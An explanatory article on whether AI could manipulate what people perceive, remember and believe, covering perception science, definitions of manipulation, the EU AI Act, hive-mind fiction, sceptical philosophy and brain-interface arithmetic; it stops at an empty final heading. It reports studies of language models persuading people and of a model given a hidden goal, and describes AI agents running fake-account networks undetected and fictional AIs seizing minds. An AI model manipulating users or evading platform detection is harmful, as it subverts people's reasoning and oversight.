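# Could AI Manipulate Perceived Reality Through Connected Human Minds?

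## Perception, belief and the ways into a mind

Perceived reality is what a person experiences, remembers and takes to be true about the world. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems change what people believe through ordinary channels such as conversation, and researchers have measured by how much. No existing technology can directly control human experience through linked brains. Science fiction has long imagined an AI doing this by joining people into a hive mind, in which several minds are linked so closely that they share thoughts or act under common control.

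The hardware for direct control is crude. In October 2026 Rush University Medical Center announced that its surgeons had placed 544 electrodes in the brain of a blind volunteer, the third person to receive this device. Laws (2026) reports in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* that the team behind the device compares the result to looking through the holes of a colander. Links between brains carry even less information. *When Two Become One* (2024), a paper on the ethics of such links, describes the 2019 BrainNet experiment, in which two people sent a third their decisions about rotating the blocks in a Tetris-like game.

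The evidence is much stronger for belief. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 42,000 people in the UK argued about politics with 19 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Their attitudes moved about 10 points further than a control group's on a 0-to-100 scale. But an experimenter has the participants' attention from the start. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found only limited evidence on how well AI persuades in everyday settings.

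### Seeing a fire, remembering one, believing in one

Suppose Anna is sure the next street is on fire, but it isn't. "Manipulating reality" could mean three different things here. Someone might have changed a sensation, so that she sees an orange glow over the roofs where there is none. They might have changed a memory, so that she recalls passing flames on the way home when she didn't. Or they might have changed only a belief. In that case she has seen no fire and remembers none, but she received a message about one and trusted it.

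False sensations and false beliefs can occur separately. People can have a false sensation and know that it is false, which psychiatrists call a pseudohallucination (Hewitt, Amaya and colleagues, 2025, *Stroboscopically induced visual hallucinations*). If Anna knows she has an implant that produces lights, she may see a glow over the roofs and not call anyone. Belief without sensation is even more common, since most of what people know about streets they are not standing in came from other people or from a screen. A false memory would probably be harder to correct than a rumour, because Anna would think she had witnessed the event herself.

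Someone who wants to use Anna usually wants her to do something, such as leave the house or send money to a relief fund, and she acts on what she believes. A false sensation helps him only so far as it produces the belief he needs, so creating one, though the most dramatic kind of manipulation, is needlessly indirect for most purposes.

### Signals and expectations

Perception does not work like a photograph. According to *Effects of Hallucination Proneness and Sensory Resolution on Prior Biases* (2023), a large body of evidence supports models in which the brain combines two things: the signal arriving from the senses, and an expectation drawn from context and past experience. Each counts in proportion to its reliability. In the simplest version the result is a weighted average:

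percept = w × signal + (1 − w) × expectation

Here w lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the signal gets cleaner. In an example with invented numbers, the signal from Anna's eyes as she looks out her window indicates a glow of 10 out of 100, but she has heard sirens and expects 80. She sees a glow of 17 on a clear night, when w is 0.9, and 59 in fog, when w is 0.3.

A false experience can enter through the signal or through the expectation. Introducing one through the signal is easy. Hewitt and colleagues review two centuries of work on flashing light, which at roughly 5 to 50 flashes a second, usually through closed eyelids, makes people see vivid colours and geometric patterns. The physiologist Jan Purkinje, who published the first known description in 1819, produced the effect with a candle by waving his hands in front of his closed eyes. Whoever runs the lamp can choose the frequency, brightness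 and colour of the light, but not the scene a person sees. Checkerboards, tunnels and spirals are common, images with a meaning are rarer, and reports vary considerably between people. Flashing light could therefore make Anna see something false, but making her see that particular street on fire is much harder, unless someone simply shows her a picture of it.

Expectations are harder to manipulate. *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* (2025) summarises the predictive account of the mind, on which hallucinations arise when expectations receive too much weight relative to the senses. Experiments give this some support. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026) reports that people prone to hallucinations rely more on what they expect, though studies disagree about where the expectation comes from. In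 some, these people rely more on a cue that the experimenter has taught them. Others suggest that they have a standing tendency to hear speech in noise, whatever the experimenter does.

That disagreement bears on manipulation, because an outsider can exploit an expectation far more easily if he can also plant it. Talk might plausibly change how someone interprets an unclear signal, so that a smear of evening cloud looks to Anna like smoke. But none of this work implies that a chatbot could talk a healthy person into hallucinating a fire.

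### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Most attempts on Anna will aim at her beliefs, and writers use the words for such attempts in different ways. Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use the word in this broad sense, adding that the person must be able, at least in theory, to resist. They then divide it into rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation. (Simon keeps "persuasion" for the rational kind alone, so the same word covers less in his article.)

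Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that this is usually done by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion, by contrast, restricts what a person can do, by force or by a threat too serious to refuse.

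A neighbour who shows Anna the fire brigade's incident log is persuading her rationally. If he tells her that a good mother would not stop to check, he is manipulating her, whether or not there is a fire. If he tells her there is a fire when he knows there isn't, he is deceiving her. If he drags her out of the house, he is coercing her, which hardly depends on what she believes.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while also shaming the client's body. Philosophers also have not agreed on what makes any influence manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains.

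Philosophers have defined manipulation in several ways, each with problems. One definition is influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would cover hypnosis and subliminal advertising, if they worked as well as people imagine, but not guilt trips, whose victims may think about little else. Broadening it to all non-rational influence would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Other philosophers equate manipulation with trickery. This fits Iago, who fills Othello with baseless suspicion, but not a teenager who nags for a phone without tricking anyone. Defining manipulation as pressure covers the teenager but not Iago. A definition could count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, but it wouldn't explain what the two have in common. Shlomo Cohen has given up on a strict definition and treats manipulation as a cluster of features that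 an influence can have more or less of.

Massimo Renzo rejects the idea that manipulation bypasses the victim's reasoning. In his view, the manipulator uses that reasoning for his own ends. This account fits AI uncomfortably well. A chatbot could tell Anna only true things: that street had a fire in 2019, the month has been dry, a fire engine went past ten minutes ago. Each is a reason of sorts, and she may draw a sensible conclusion from them, but the selection misleads her. Whether this is manipulation depends on whether a slanted choice of truths counts as misrepresenting information, and reasonable people will differ on that. Bengio and colleagues report the same disagreement among AI researchers. It makes monitoring a model for manipulation harder, because a developer must first decide what to look for.

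European law avoids some of this by focusing on harm. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI practices, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists the conditions. Someone must market or use an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must distort behaviour by impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, count the attempt itself as a harm because it subverts the person's reasoning, and they treat any bad consequences separately. If a chatbot frightens Anna with false reports and she stays in her armchair, they would record a harm, but the European ban might well not apply.

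### A human operator or an AI acting on its own

A swindler who tells a language model to write to Anna about the fire is a human operator using a tool. An autonomous AI system chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Many interesting cases fall between these two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases a target such as time spent on a platform. Such a system could end up alarming Anna about fires because alarm keeps her reading, even though nobody chose that. Akbulut and colleagues tested a related case by giving a model a hidden goal without telling it to use manipulative tactics.

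Accounts of manipulation differ on whether something without intentions can manipulate. Some imply that it cannot, while others drop the requirement of intent or say that software manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk's criterion is a lack of concern about whether the influence shows people any good reasons, which an engagement algorithm could easily meet. A definition based only on what happens to the victim's reasoning does not have to settle the question. European lawmakers also chose not to depend on intent. Under the European Commission's *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage of the AI Act, a provider need not have meant to cause significant harm, though the recital makes an exception for distortions caused by outside factors the provider could not reasonably have foreseen.

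The distinction still matters for deciding how to respond. The police can look for a swindler, but if nobody gave the order, the remedy has to come from how developers train the system and what they allow it to access.

### Four routes to Anna

The most direct route is to stimulate Anna's brain. To make her see a glow, someone needs a device that can reach the visual part of her brain, control over its pulses, and a map from those pulses to what she in particular sees. At present, surgeons, engineers and clinics hold these things. The operation for the device that Laws describes takes about four hours, and recipients cannot use it to recognise a face or read, so it is far from able to produce a convincing street fire. An AI acting on its own would have to take control of hardware that people had already installed. Even then, many of the best-known implants would be no use to it, because they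 lack write access, the ability to put signals into a brain. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms* (2026) explains that Neuralink's "Telepathy" implants, for instance, detect from brain activity that a paralysed user wants to move a cursor or click. Popular descriptions of these implants as exchanging thoughts are wrong.

An operator can make Anna see and hear false things without surgery by controlling what reaches her eyes and ears, such as a video of the burning street or a phone call in her brother's voice. The deception could fail if she looks out of the window, but a virtual-reality headset would block that view while she wore it. Recital 29 of the AI Act lists virtual reality and machine-brain interfaces as ways to gain more control over what people perceive. The Act also covers images that flash by too quickly to notice, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy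 describes the power of subliminal messages as "almost certainly wildly exaggerated" in the popular imagination. Anyone with a video generator could be the operator. An autonomous system would need an account and somewhere to publish, or a phone line.

Influencing Anna through conversation requires control over what a chatbot tells her, as well as her attention and some of her trust. Simon thinks getting someone's attention is the harder part. According to El-Sayed and colleagues, a chatbot that has her attention has advantages over a leaflet because it can adapt to each of her replies, it can move her in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of the conversation. Long exchanges of this kind also appear in reports of chatbot-related delusions. Several parties share control over what the chatbot says. The developer trains the model, a business may add standing instructions, and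 users' ratings can feed into later training. Bengio and colleagues warn that training on such feedback may reward a model for manipulating people, even if nobody intends it.

The last route is through the apparent opinions of other people. Suppose Anna initially puts the odds of a fire at 1 to 1,000, and a neighbour's post about one is four times as likely if the fire is real as if it isn't. Five independent posts multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024, so she should now think a fire about as likely as not. If one operator wrote all five, they deserve roughly the weight of a single post, and the odds should be only 4 to 1,000. Anna can do this calculation correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because she can't tell how many witnesses there are. A manipulator therefore has to control a set of accounts and make it seem that separate people run them. A person with a language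 model can write for all of them at once. A group of AI agents could do the same in pursuit of a goal that someone gave them for another purpose, provided they could open the accounts and keep the platform from noticing.

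## How fiction and philosophy imagine a machine controlling experience

Writers who imagine a machine taking over someone's experience usually put the machine in the brain rather than have it use forged phone calls or fake accounts. Philosophers have told similar stories since the seventeenth century, but to ask whether a person in that position would be wrong about everything. Neither group has had to build anything, so their stories are poor evidence about what is possible. They are more useful for working out what a controller would need and what a victim could notice.

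### From insect colonies to linked people

Fiction about group minds predates the computer. H. G. Wells described an alien hive society in *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), and in David H. Keller's *The Human Termites* (1929) ancient central intelligences direct the world's termites and plan to conquer everyone else. Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) contains the first known use of "group mind" in science fiction. "Hive mind" appeared in Edmond Hamilton's *The Face of the Deep* (1942), but only as a comparison with bees. Early authors mostly treated the idea as a horror. In Robert Heinlein's *The Puppet Masters* (1951), alien slugs attach themselves to people and control them. Theodore Sturgeon was more hopeful in *More Than Human* (1953), in which a few outcasts with different gifts learn to act as one organism. Matthews (2023), in *Hive and Distributed Mind*, finds both attitudes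 throughout the genre, the hope of a closer union and the fear that someone will force people into it and control them. Most of the early books linked minds through telepathy or biology. Later authors used computers, which meant that somebody could program the link.

### The Nexus trilogy

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist who spent 13 years at Microsoft, imagined the programmable version in unusual detail in his novels *Nexus* (2012), *Crux* (2013) and *Apex* (2015). People at parties in 2040 take an illegal drug, also called Nexus, which is a silvery fluid full of nanomachines small enough to pass from the blood into the brain. In Michigan Public's *Nexus*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank explains that the machines coat the surfaces of the neurons and map the connections between them. The user hallucinates during this "calibration phase" and then starts to perceive other people's thoughts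 once the hallucinations stop. Naam calls the drug "definitely fictional" in *Re-Wiring the Brain*. Researchers have proposed nanorobots for a similar job, but nobody has built them.

The drug's nanomachines can detect and influence the activity of neurons. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Nexus continues in Crux by Ramez Naam* (2013), they also exchange signals with nanomachines in nearby brains, and repeaters or the internet can extend the range. Graduate student Kaden Lane and his friends work out how to make the drug permanent and how to program it. Boing Boing's *Nexus* (2012) describes how they build a virtual machine (a computer that exists only as software) on top of the nanomachines and install an operating system like Linux on it. People can then write apps for the brain that adjust the user's mood or add new layers to what the user sees and hears.

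StoryBundle's *Nexus by Ramez Naam* reprints the novel's first chapter, in which Kade tests an app called Don Juan at a party. When a woman asks him a question, the app drafts several replies, picks one within milliseconds and stimulates the speech areas of his brain. Kade "heard himself say" that he loves to dance, and he wonders who writes these lines. The app controls his speech without changing his beliefs, so he knows what is happening. A second program then moves his limbs, but it overloads the connection and his body goes into spasm. He has to give the halt command several times before the system stops.

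Minds can share thoughts to different degrees. In one scene that Matthews quotes, a woman feels eleven other minds at once and can follow each one's thoughts separately. In another, Kade links to a group of monks whose minds merge into a single awareness that observes itself. The monks can do this because they have practised controlling their attention for years, and beginners find it much harder.

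Naam's characters also put memories into one another. Watson Cole, a former soldier, has nightmares about a war because his captors used Nexus to force memories from the war's victims into him. He knows that the memories belong to other people, but they seem to be accurate, and they turn him against the war. This case is hard to fit into the definitions of manipulation, because his captors changed his mind with the truth but gave him no way to refuse it. Su-Yong Shu, a Chinese neuroscientist, gives Kade a false memory of their conversation so that the American agency that sent him to spy on her will not learn what she said. Sam, an agent working with Kade, uses a mantra to replace her own memories with those of a made-up woman called Robyn Rodriguez. She believes that she is Robyn until Mai, a girl born with Nexus in her brain, brings the real memories back.

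Before handing their code to the US government, Kade and his friend Rangan hide a backdoor in it, a secret way in that does not need the user's permission. In an afterword that a reader quotes in LibraryThing's *Ramez Naam Reviews*, Naam explains that he based it on a real hack that Ken Thompson, a co-inventor of the Unix operating system, described in a 1984 lecture. Thompson altered a compiler, the program that translates code people can read into code a computer can run. The altered compiler added a secret password to the program that checks logins, and it added the same alteration to any new compiler it produced. Someone could read every line of the human-readable code and find nothing wrong. Similarly, a Nexus user could inspect every app she has installed and still miss the one that lets Kade in.

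By the second novel, *Crux*, more than a million people use Nexus, and Kade has access codes to every mind running the version he released, according to Publishers Weekly. He uses them to hunt criminals. When he catches Bogdan, who has used the drug for theft and sexual assault, he rewires him so that violence, arousal and even programming bring on nausea and crippling anxiety. Bogdan asks what gives him the right, and Kade answers that he made the technology. Elsewhere in the novel, someone turns a man named Steve Travers into a remote-controlled assassin who shoots at the president and deliberately misses. A government scientist works out that the attack was meant to win the president an election. Much of the mind control in these books therefore comes from people with ordinary motives.

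Shu, the most dangerous character in the trilogy, also began as a human. As she was dying, molecular devices scanned her brain, and a quantum computer now runs the copy. Chinese officials cut her off from the world and make her do military work, and the isolation drives her mad. In *Apex*, a fragment of her mind, the Avatar, occupies the brain of her young daughter Ling. Rocky's *Apex Review* (2015) describes how Ling can only watch while the Avatar uses her body and takes over the minds of her father and many others. Shu then tries to seize the world's electronic systems and remake the world to her liking. Reason's *Posthuman Page-Turner* calls her a "posthuman artificial intelligence", but nobody designed or trained her. She wants revenge for what people did to her, so readers learn little from the novels about how an AI built from scratch might come to want the same power.

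Karen Burnham, an engineer who reviewed the first book for Strange Horizons, complained of "handwaved magical nanotech". Naam might partly agree, since he says in his afterword to *Apex*, as quoted by Mal Warwick on Books, that he would be surprised if brain-computer interfaces came anywhere near this level by 2040.

### Who controls, and who can tell

Other writers divide the same parts differently. The table compares Naam's trilogy with the films *The Matrix* (1999) and *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), Rudy Rucker's novel *Postsingular* (2007), and the Borg, a species in *Star Trek* that absorbs other species.

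| Work | Who controls | Channel | Can victims tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus trilogy | Anyone with the backdoor, and later Shu | Nanomachines on neurons, with a wireless link | Usually, if someone moves their bodies; not if someone changes their memories |
| *Star Trek* (the Borg) | The collective, later with a queen | Nanoprobes and implants | Yes, at least afterwards |
| *The Matrix* | Machines | A cable into the brain and a simulated world | Almost never |
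| *Ghost in the Shell* | A program called the Puppet Master | A network connection to a partly artificial brain | Not until someone tells them |
| *Postsingular* | The Big Pig, a mind living on a network of nanomachines | Self-copying nanomachines called orphids | Sometimes |

The Borg in *Star Trek* change what people want without deceiving them. *Everybody and Nobody* (Sinnreich, Lingel and colleagues, 2016) places them among the collectivist villains of the Cold War, since they first appeared in 1989, a few months before the Berlin Wall fell. Nanoprobes bring a captured person into one shared consciousness, which erases her individual character and makes every decision for the good of the group. She still sees her surroundings as she did before. Seven of Nine, whom a starship crew frees from the collective, at times wishes to go back. Her case is arguably harder to put right than a deception,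 because she has no particular false belief to correct.

In *The Matrix*, machines keep people in pods and feed a simulated city of 1999 into their brains, while the real year is around 2199. Everyone is in the same simulation. If the hero, Neo, doubted the sun outside his window, his neighbours would all honestly confirm it, because the same computer supplied what each of them saw. A few people discover the deception, and one of them, Cypher, dislikes the real world so much that he asks the machines to put him back and make him forget.

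In *Ghost in the Shell*, a hacker changes a man's memories but not what he currently perceives. Many people in the story's future Japan have partly artificial brains connected to a network, and a skilled hacker can break into them. A rubbish collector believes that he has a wife who wants a divorce and a small daughter he misses. Police officers tell him that he has neither and has lived alone for years. He has been showing a colleague what he thinks is a photograph of his daughter, but it is a picture of himself. The deception works partly because he sees the street and his lorry accurately, so nothing around him looks wrong. The Puppet Master, who hacked him, is closer than Shu to what people now fear from AI, because its makers built it for espionage and it developed aims of its own.

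Rucker's orphids spread across the world within a day or so and connect everyone to a network that works somewhat like telepathy. Software pests torment one woman for criticising a presidential candidate and refusing to run his advertisements, and she knows she is under attack. Another character, Jayjay, falls into a coma while the Big Pig runs a simulated life in his head. He marries twice, becomes a physicist and dies at 86, having lived about sixty years in six hours, nearly 88,000 times normal speed. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, and in that time Jayjay would have to live through almost a minute and a half. His neurons could not keep up, so the orphids would have to do most of his thinking, which makes it unclear whether the life was his.

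### The demon and the vat

In the *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes looked for beliefs that he could not doubt. He had often dreamed that he was sitting by the fire when he was in bed, so he could not fully trust his senses. But two and three make five even in a dream, so he imagined a deceiver powerful enough to make him go wrong even when he added two and three. He then imagined a malicious demon that spends all its energy on misleading him about the sky, the earth and his own hands. However much the demon deceived him, he could still be certain that he existed, because he had to exist in order to be deceived.

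The philosopher David Chalmers sets out the sceptical argument that grew from this: we cannot know that no demon produces all our experiences, so we cannot know that we have hands, or that any other claim about the outside world is true. In the modern version, a scientist keeps a brain alive in a vat and feeds it signals from a computer. This change matters for a study of manipulation, because the scientist controls what reaches the brain but leaves its reasoning alone, whereas Descartes's deceiver can corrupt the reasoning too. *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat* (Wright, 1992) reports the usual view that philosophers have merely changed the example. Kade's backdoor is closer to the demon, since it lets him change what Bogdan can bear to think about.

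Putnam argued in *Brains in a vat*, a chapter of his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, that the vat hypothesis refutes itself. He asks us to imagine people on a planet without trees, who have never seen or imagined one. A spaceship accidentally drops a picture of a tree, which to them shows some strange object. Even if one of them forms a mental image exactly like our image of a tree, it is not an image of a tree. Putnam concludes that for a thought to be about trees, the thinker needs some connection with them, such as having seen one or having learned the word from people who had.

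Brains that have always lived in vats have no such connection. If their word "tree" refers to anything, it refers to whatever in the computer's program gives them experiences of trees, and the same is true of "brain" and "vat". Suppose that Anna, the woman from the earlier examples, says "I am a brain in a vat". The argument has three steps:

1. If Anna has always been a brain in a vat, her word "vat" does not refer to real vats. Her sentence is about vats in the simulation, and it is false, because in the simulation she has a body and is standing in her kitchen.
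2. If Anna is not a brain in a vat, her sentence is false in the ordinary way.
3. Either way, her sentence is false.

The sentence is therefore rather like "I do not exist", which is false whenever anyone thinks it.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, it is far from clear what this proves. One difficulty is that Anna could know her sentence is false without knowing what it means. To conclude that she is not in a vat, she has to know that her word "vat" refers to vats, and a sceptic will reply that a brain in a vat would feel just as sure of that. Putnam's defenders can answer that she can hardly doubt what "vat" refers to, because she would have to use the word to state the doubt.

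Putnam's argument also depends on an odd assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* explains that his brains have always been in their vats and that the arrangement came about at random, without evil scientists or renegade machines. A designer who knew about real trees might supply the missing connection between the brains' word "tree" and real trees. The machines in *The Matrix* modelled their simulation on a real human city, so Neo's word "city" may well refer to real cities by way of the machines. Every story in the table has a controller who knows the outside world, so I would not expect Putnam's argument to work cleanly for any of them.

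### Are people in a Matrix wrong about their world?

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, an essay for the film's official website, accepts that nobody can rule out living in a simulation but denies that its lifelong inhabitants would be badly mistaken. In his view, the hypothesis that Anna has always lived in a simulation is about what her world is made of. It says that someone outside her space and time created her world, that computation underlies its physics, and that her mind lies outside that physics but exchanges signals with it. Many religious people believe in such a creator, some scientists suspect that physics rests on computation, and Descartes thought that the mind was separate from matter. None of these beliefs implies that there are no tables. If Anna lives in a simulation, she still has tables, which are made of bits.

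Chalmers therefore thinks Neo is right when he believes, at the start of the film, that he has hair, even though his body in the pod is bald. All his life Neo has used the word "hair" for virtual hair, and he does have virtual hair.

An obvious objection is that a simulated fire does not burn anything. Chalmers replies that a simulation detailed enough to follow every particle has the kind of causal structure that could underlie real physics, and that it makes no difference who runs the computation or why. The simulation also has to connect to the inhabitants' experiences in the right way, which a Matrix does. Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke both deny that the objects in a simulation would be real, and Peacocke also rejects the claim that we cannot know we are outside one. Chalmers (2024) replies to both in *The Simulation Hypothesis*. Horgan argues that a simulation does not meet the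 conditions for our word "space" to refer to anything in it. Chalmers answers that this judgement seems to come from theory, and that clear intuitions about experience do not support it.

Even if Chalmers is right, the machines could still manipulate people in the simulation. He allows that a simulation's creators might interfere with it, which would leave its inhabitants with much less control over events than they think. The machines could also deceive people about the virtual world itself, for example by giving Neo a memory of a fire that never happened in the simulated city.

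### Deceived since yesterday

Most of the victims in the Nexus trilogy, and the rubbish collector too, had ordinary lives before someone interfered with them. Suppose someone connected Anna to a simulation last night, after forty years in the real world, and this morning she sees flames over the next street. She learned the words "street" and "fire" from real streets and fires, so her belief that there is a fire there is about the real street, and it is false. Putnam's argument does not apply to her, because if her captor has put her brain in a vat and she says so, her statement is true.

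Chalmers reaches the same conclusion about the Recent Matrix Hypothesis. In his example, someone in a laboratory in Tucson has been in a simulation since yesterday and believes that he is in a Las Vegas casino. He is wrong about the casino but still right about where he was born and that there is water in the oceans, since he formed those beliefs before the simulation began. If someone had instead created both the person and the simulation last night, complete with forty years of memories, most of her beliefs about the present would be true and many of her beliefs about the past would be false. The rubbish collector differs from both because he has a real past and lives in a real city but remembers a family that never existed, and no theory of reference can make those memories true.

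A simulation can also be complete in time but limited in space. In a talk that Hughes reported for *The Badger Herald*, Chalmers compared such a simulation to the town in *The Truman Show*, a 1998 film about a man who grows up on a television set without knowing it. If the simulation's inhabitants left, they would find that many of their beliefs about the outside world were false. The smallest case is a single addition to an otherwise accurate view, such as a Nexus app that adds a glow to the real rooftops Anna sees, which would leave her wrong only about the glow.

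So neither argument helps much with someone deceived recently or in part. Unlike Neo, though, such a person can check what she perceives. A lifelong inhabitant of a simulation has nothing outside it to compare it with (though if Chalmers is right, few of his beliefs are false). Anna has forty years of memories to compare it with. If the simulated kitchen lacks the burn mark she left on the worktop in March, she may start to wonder. If her captor has added only a glow, she can walk to the next street and feel whether it is hot.

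### Five requirements

To control experience as these stories describe, a machine would need to read the brain in detail, write to it in detail, use a code that works across different brains, have goals of its own, and keep the victim from finding out.

The machine needs to read the brain because experience depends on what the person does. When Neo tries to walk in *The Matrix*, the machines have to detect the attempt and move the simulated street past him, or the illusion breaks at his first step. Someone who captured Anna last night would also have to search her memory to reproduce the burn mark and everything else she might look for. The film's machines avoid this problem by connecting people from birth, so nobody has earlier memories to match.

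Write access has to be very fine-grained. Kade and his friends run their operating system on hundreds of millions of nanomachines. If one brain held 500 million, each would serve about 200 of its roughly 100 billion neurons. The blind volunteer's implant has far fewer contacts, with 544 electrodes, but even Kade's connection overloads when a program tries to move his body. A whole false scene would presumably need more capacity. A false memory might need a different kind of signal, since the person must be able to recall it years later and find that it fits with the rest of her life.

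The controller also needs to know which signals mean what in each brain. Naam points to a general rule in neuroscience that seeing a red triangle, remembering one and imagining one involve roughly the same neurons. If that is right, an engineer who can read a brain has a good idea of where to write to it. But the rule applies only within a single brain, and the neurons that respond to a red triangle in one person may not correspond to those in another. Naam deals with this through the calibration phase, in which the nanomachines map each user separately. Connecting people from birth might make this easier, because a growing brain could adapt to whatever signals the machines sent. The problem is hardest for the Borg because they absorb many species, though their nanoprobes seem to solve it.

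The reading, the writing and the code would give somebody control, but they do not determine who. In *Crux*, a vigilante, a rapist and a president's supporters all use the same technology. For the machine itself to be the manipulator, it needs a motive, which the stories usually supply with little explanation. Shu's comes from her human life, while the Puppet Master develops its own and the film barely explains how. Unlike the other requirements, this one could not be met with better hardware.

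Concealment is the only requirement that some of the stories drop. Ling knows that the Avatar is using her body but cannot stop it, and the Borg don't need to hide either. A controller who only wants to use someone's body can let her watch. To change what she believes, he has to hide what he is doing, since she can discount a glow that she knows is false. He must conceal his means of access, as Kade and Rangan do with their backdoor, and keep her from checking her perceptions with anyone who still sees the world correctly. Sam's false identity fails because Mai, whom nobody has deceived, is linked to her mind. Linking minds gives a controller more people to deceive, but anyone he doesn't control might notice that a victim has been deceived.

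## Connecting brains to computers and to one another

A brain-computer interface records brain activity, stimulates the brain, or does both. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins, Angelica and colleagues, 2019) describes what a real version of the Nexus trilogy's nanomachines might look like. It proposes placing a microscopic robot beside every synapse, the junction where one neuron passes signals to another, and connecting the robots to computers on the internet. Nobody has built such a robot, but the proposal gives sizes, counts and data rates, so readers can check how far it is from existing technology.

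### A robot at every synapse

A clinician would inject the robots into the bloodstream, which would carry them to the brain's capillaries. These lie about 40 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) apart, so every neuron is within two or three cells of a capillary. The robots would then have to cross the blood–brain barrier, a lining of tightly joined cells that about 98% of small molecules have trouble getting through. They might find gaps in it, or push between its cells as white blood cells do to reach an infection.

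Martins and colleagues describe three kinds of robot. One endoneurobot would sit inside each neuron at the start of the axon (the neuron's output fibre), because most electrical spikes begin there. Synaptobots would monitor the synapses. Transport robots would carry the synaptobots into each neuron in batches of 24. The synaptobots would then travel along the neuron's branches at no more than about 1 µm per second, taking more than a day to cover 10 centimetres. Gliabots would occupy the glia, the cells that support neurons, and help pass data along.

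The synaptobots would send their recordings to the endoneurobots, which would feed them into a network of optical fibres that the robots had installed in the body. Transmitters in or near the skull would pass the data to a supercomputer outside, which would communicate with the cloud, the shared computers that people use over the internet.

The most striking use is "transparent shadowing". For an agreed period, an attendee would see, hear, touch, taste and smell whatever a willing host did, and millions of people might attend at once. The host would not notice the attendees, who could not control the host or, by default, access the host's thoughts or emotions. If the system let some of the host's inner speech through, an AI might first have to screen it, within about a millisecond. Martins and colleagues hope that living briefly as someone else would make people more tolerant.

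They also describe virtual worlds in which the robots supply sensations that users cannot tell from real ones and block the brain's commands to the limbs so that the real body stays still. Someone could use the same hardware to deceive a user. But nearly all the engineering detail concerns reading signals from the brain. They specify the sensors down to a volume of 3,375 cubic nanometres but say very little about how a robot would produce the taste of an orange.

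### The arithmetic

Martins and colleagues estimate that the brain processes 5.52 × 10¹⁶ bits per second across 2.42 × 10¹⁴ synapses, or about 228 bits per second for each synapse (18 spikes a second at roughly 13 bits each). The precision is misleading, because they also cite whole-brain estimates from 1.48 × 10¹¹ to 3.2 × 10²⁹ bits per second. Across that range, each synapse would handle anywhere from one bit every 27 minutes to more than a million billion bits every second. Researchers disagree about which parts of a cell process information, and so about what to count.

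The number of neurons, about 86 billion, is much firmer. An implant with 1,024 electrodes has one contact for every 84 million of them. (An electrode can pick up several neighbouring neurons, which helps a little.)

Getting the data out of the head would be hard even with the robots in place. The internal fibres could carry 10¹⁸ bits per second, about 18 times the estimated traffic. But Facebook and Microsoft's transatlantic cable carries only about 160 trillion, so one brain's estimated traffic would fill some 345 such cables. The fastest supercomputer of late 2018 could perform about two operations for each bit arriving from a single person. Martins and colleagues would reduce the load by selecting only the data relevant to a particular use, such as sight. They also cite advice that virtual reality should respond within 20 milliseconds. A signal takes about 90 milliseconds to travel from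 New York to London and back, so a machine that generated someone's surroundings would have to be fairly close to them.

The robots also take up space. The table uses the proposal's figures, except for the gliabot and transport robot totals, which come from multiplying size by number.

| Part | Volume of each | Number | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoneurobots | 10 µm³ | 86 billion | 0.86 cm³ |
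| Gliabots | 10 µm³ | 84.6 billion | 0.85 cm³ |
| Synaptobots | 0.5 µm³ | 24 to 242 trillion | 12 to 120 cm³ |
| Transport robots | 20 µm³ | about 1 trillion | 20 cm³ |
| Optical fibres | – | – | 30 cm³ |

The range for synaptobots depends on whether each one monitors ten synapses or one. Martins and colleagues note that even 120 cm³ is about 9% of the brain, just inside a recommended safe limit of 1 to 10%. That limit comes from an earlier book by Robert Freitas, a co-author of the paper. If the fibres and transport robots also sat in brain tissue, the total would be 5 to 13%, so the version with a robot at every synapse would exceed the limit.

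They list low heat among their design goals but give no figure for it. A rough calculation suggests heat would be a serious constraint. Suppose the synaptobots were limited to 20 watts in total, about as much as the brain itself uses. Each of the 242 trillion robots would then have 0.08 trillionths of a watt. Each would contain a computer capable of 100 million operations per second, so at full speed each operation could use about 8 × 10⁻²² joules. Thermodynamics sets a minimum of 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for erasing a single bit at body temperature, more than three times as much. The computers would have to be idle most of the time or compute in a way that erases almost no bits.

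Martins and colleagues do not expect the immune system to react to the robots, provided that the robots displace little tissue and do not disrupt the blood supply. They acknowledge that brain tissue reacts to today's implants, which often record well at first and then fail.

### Twenty to thirty years

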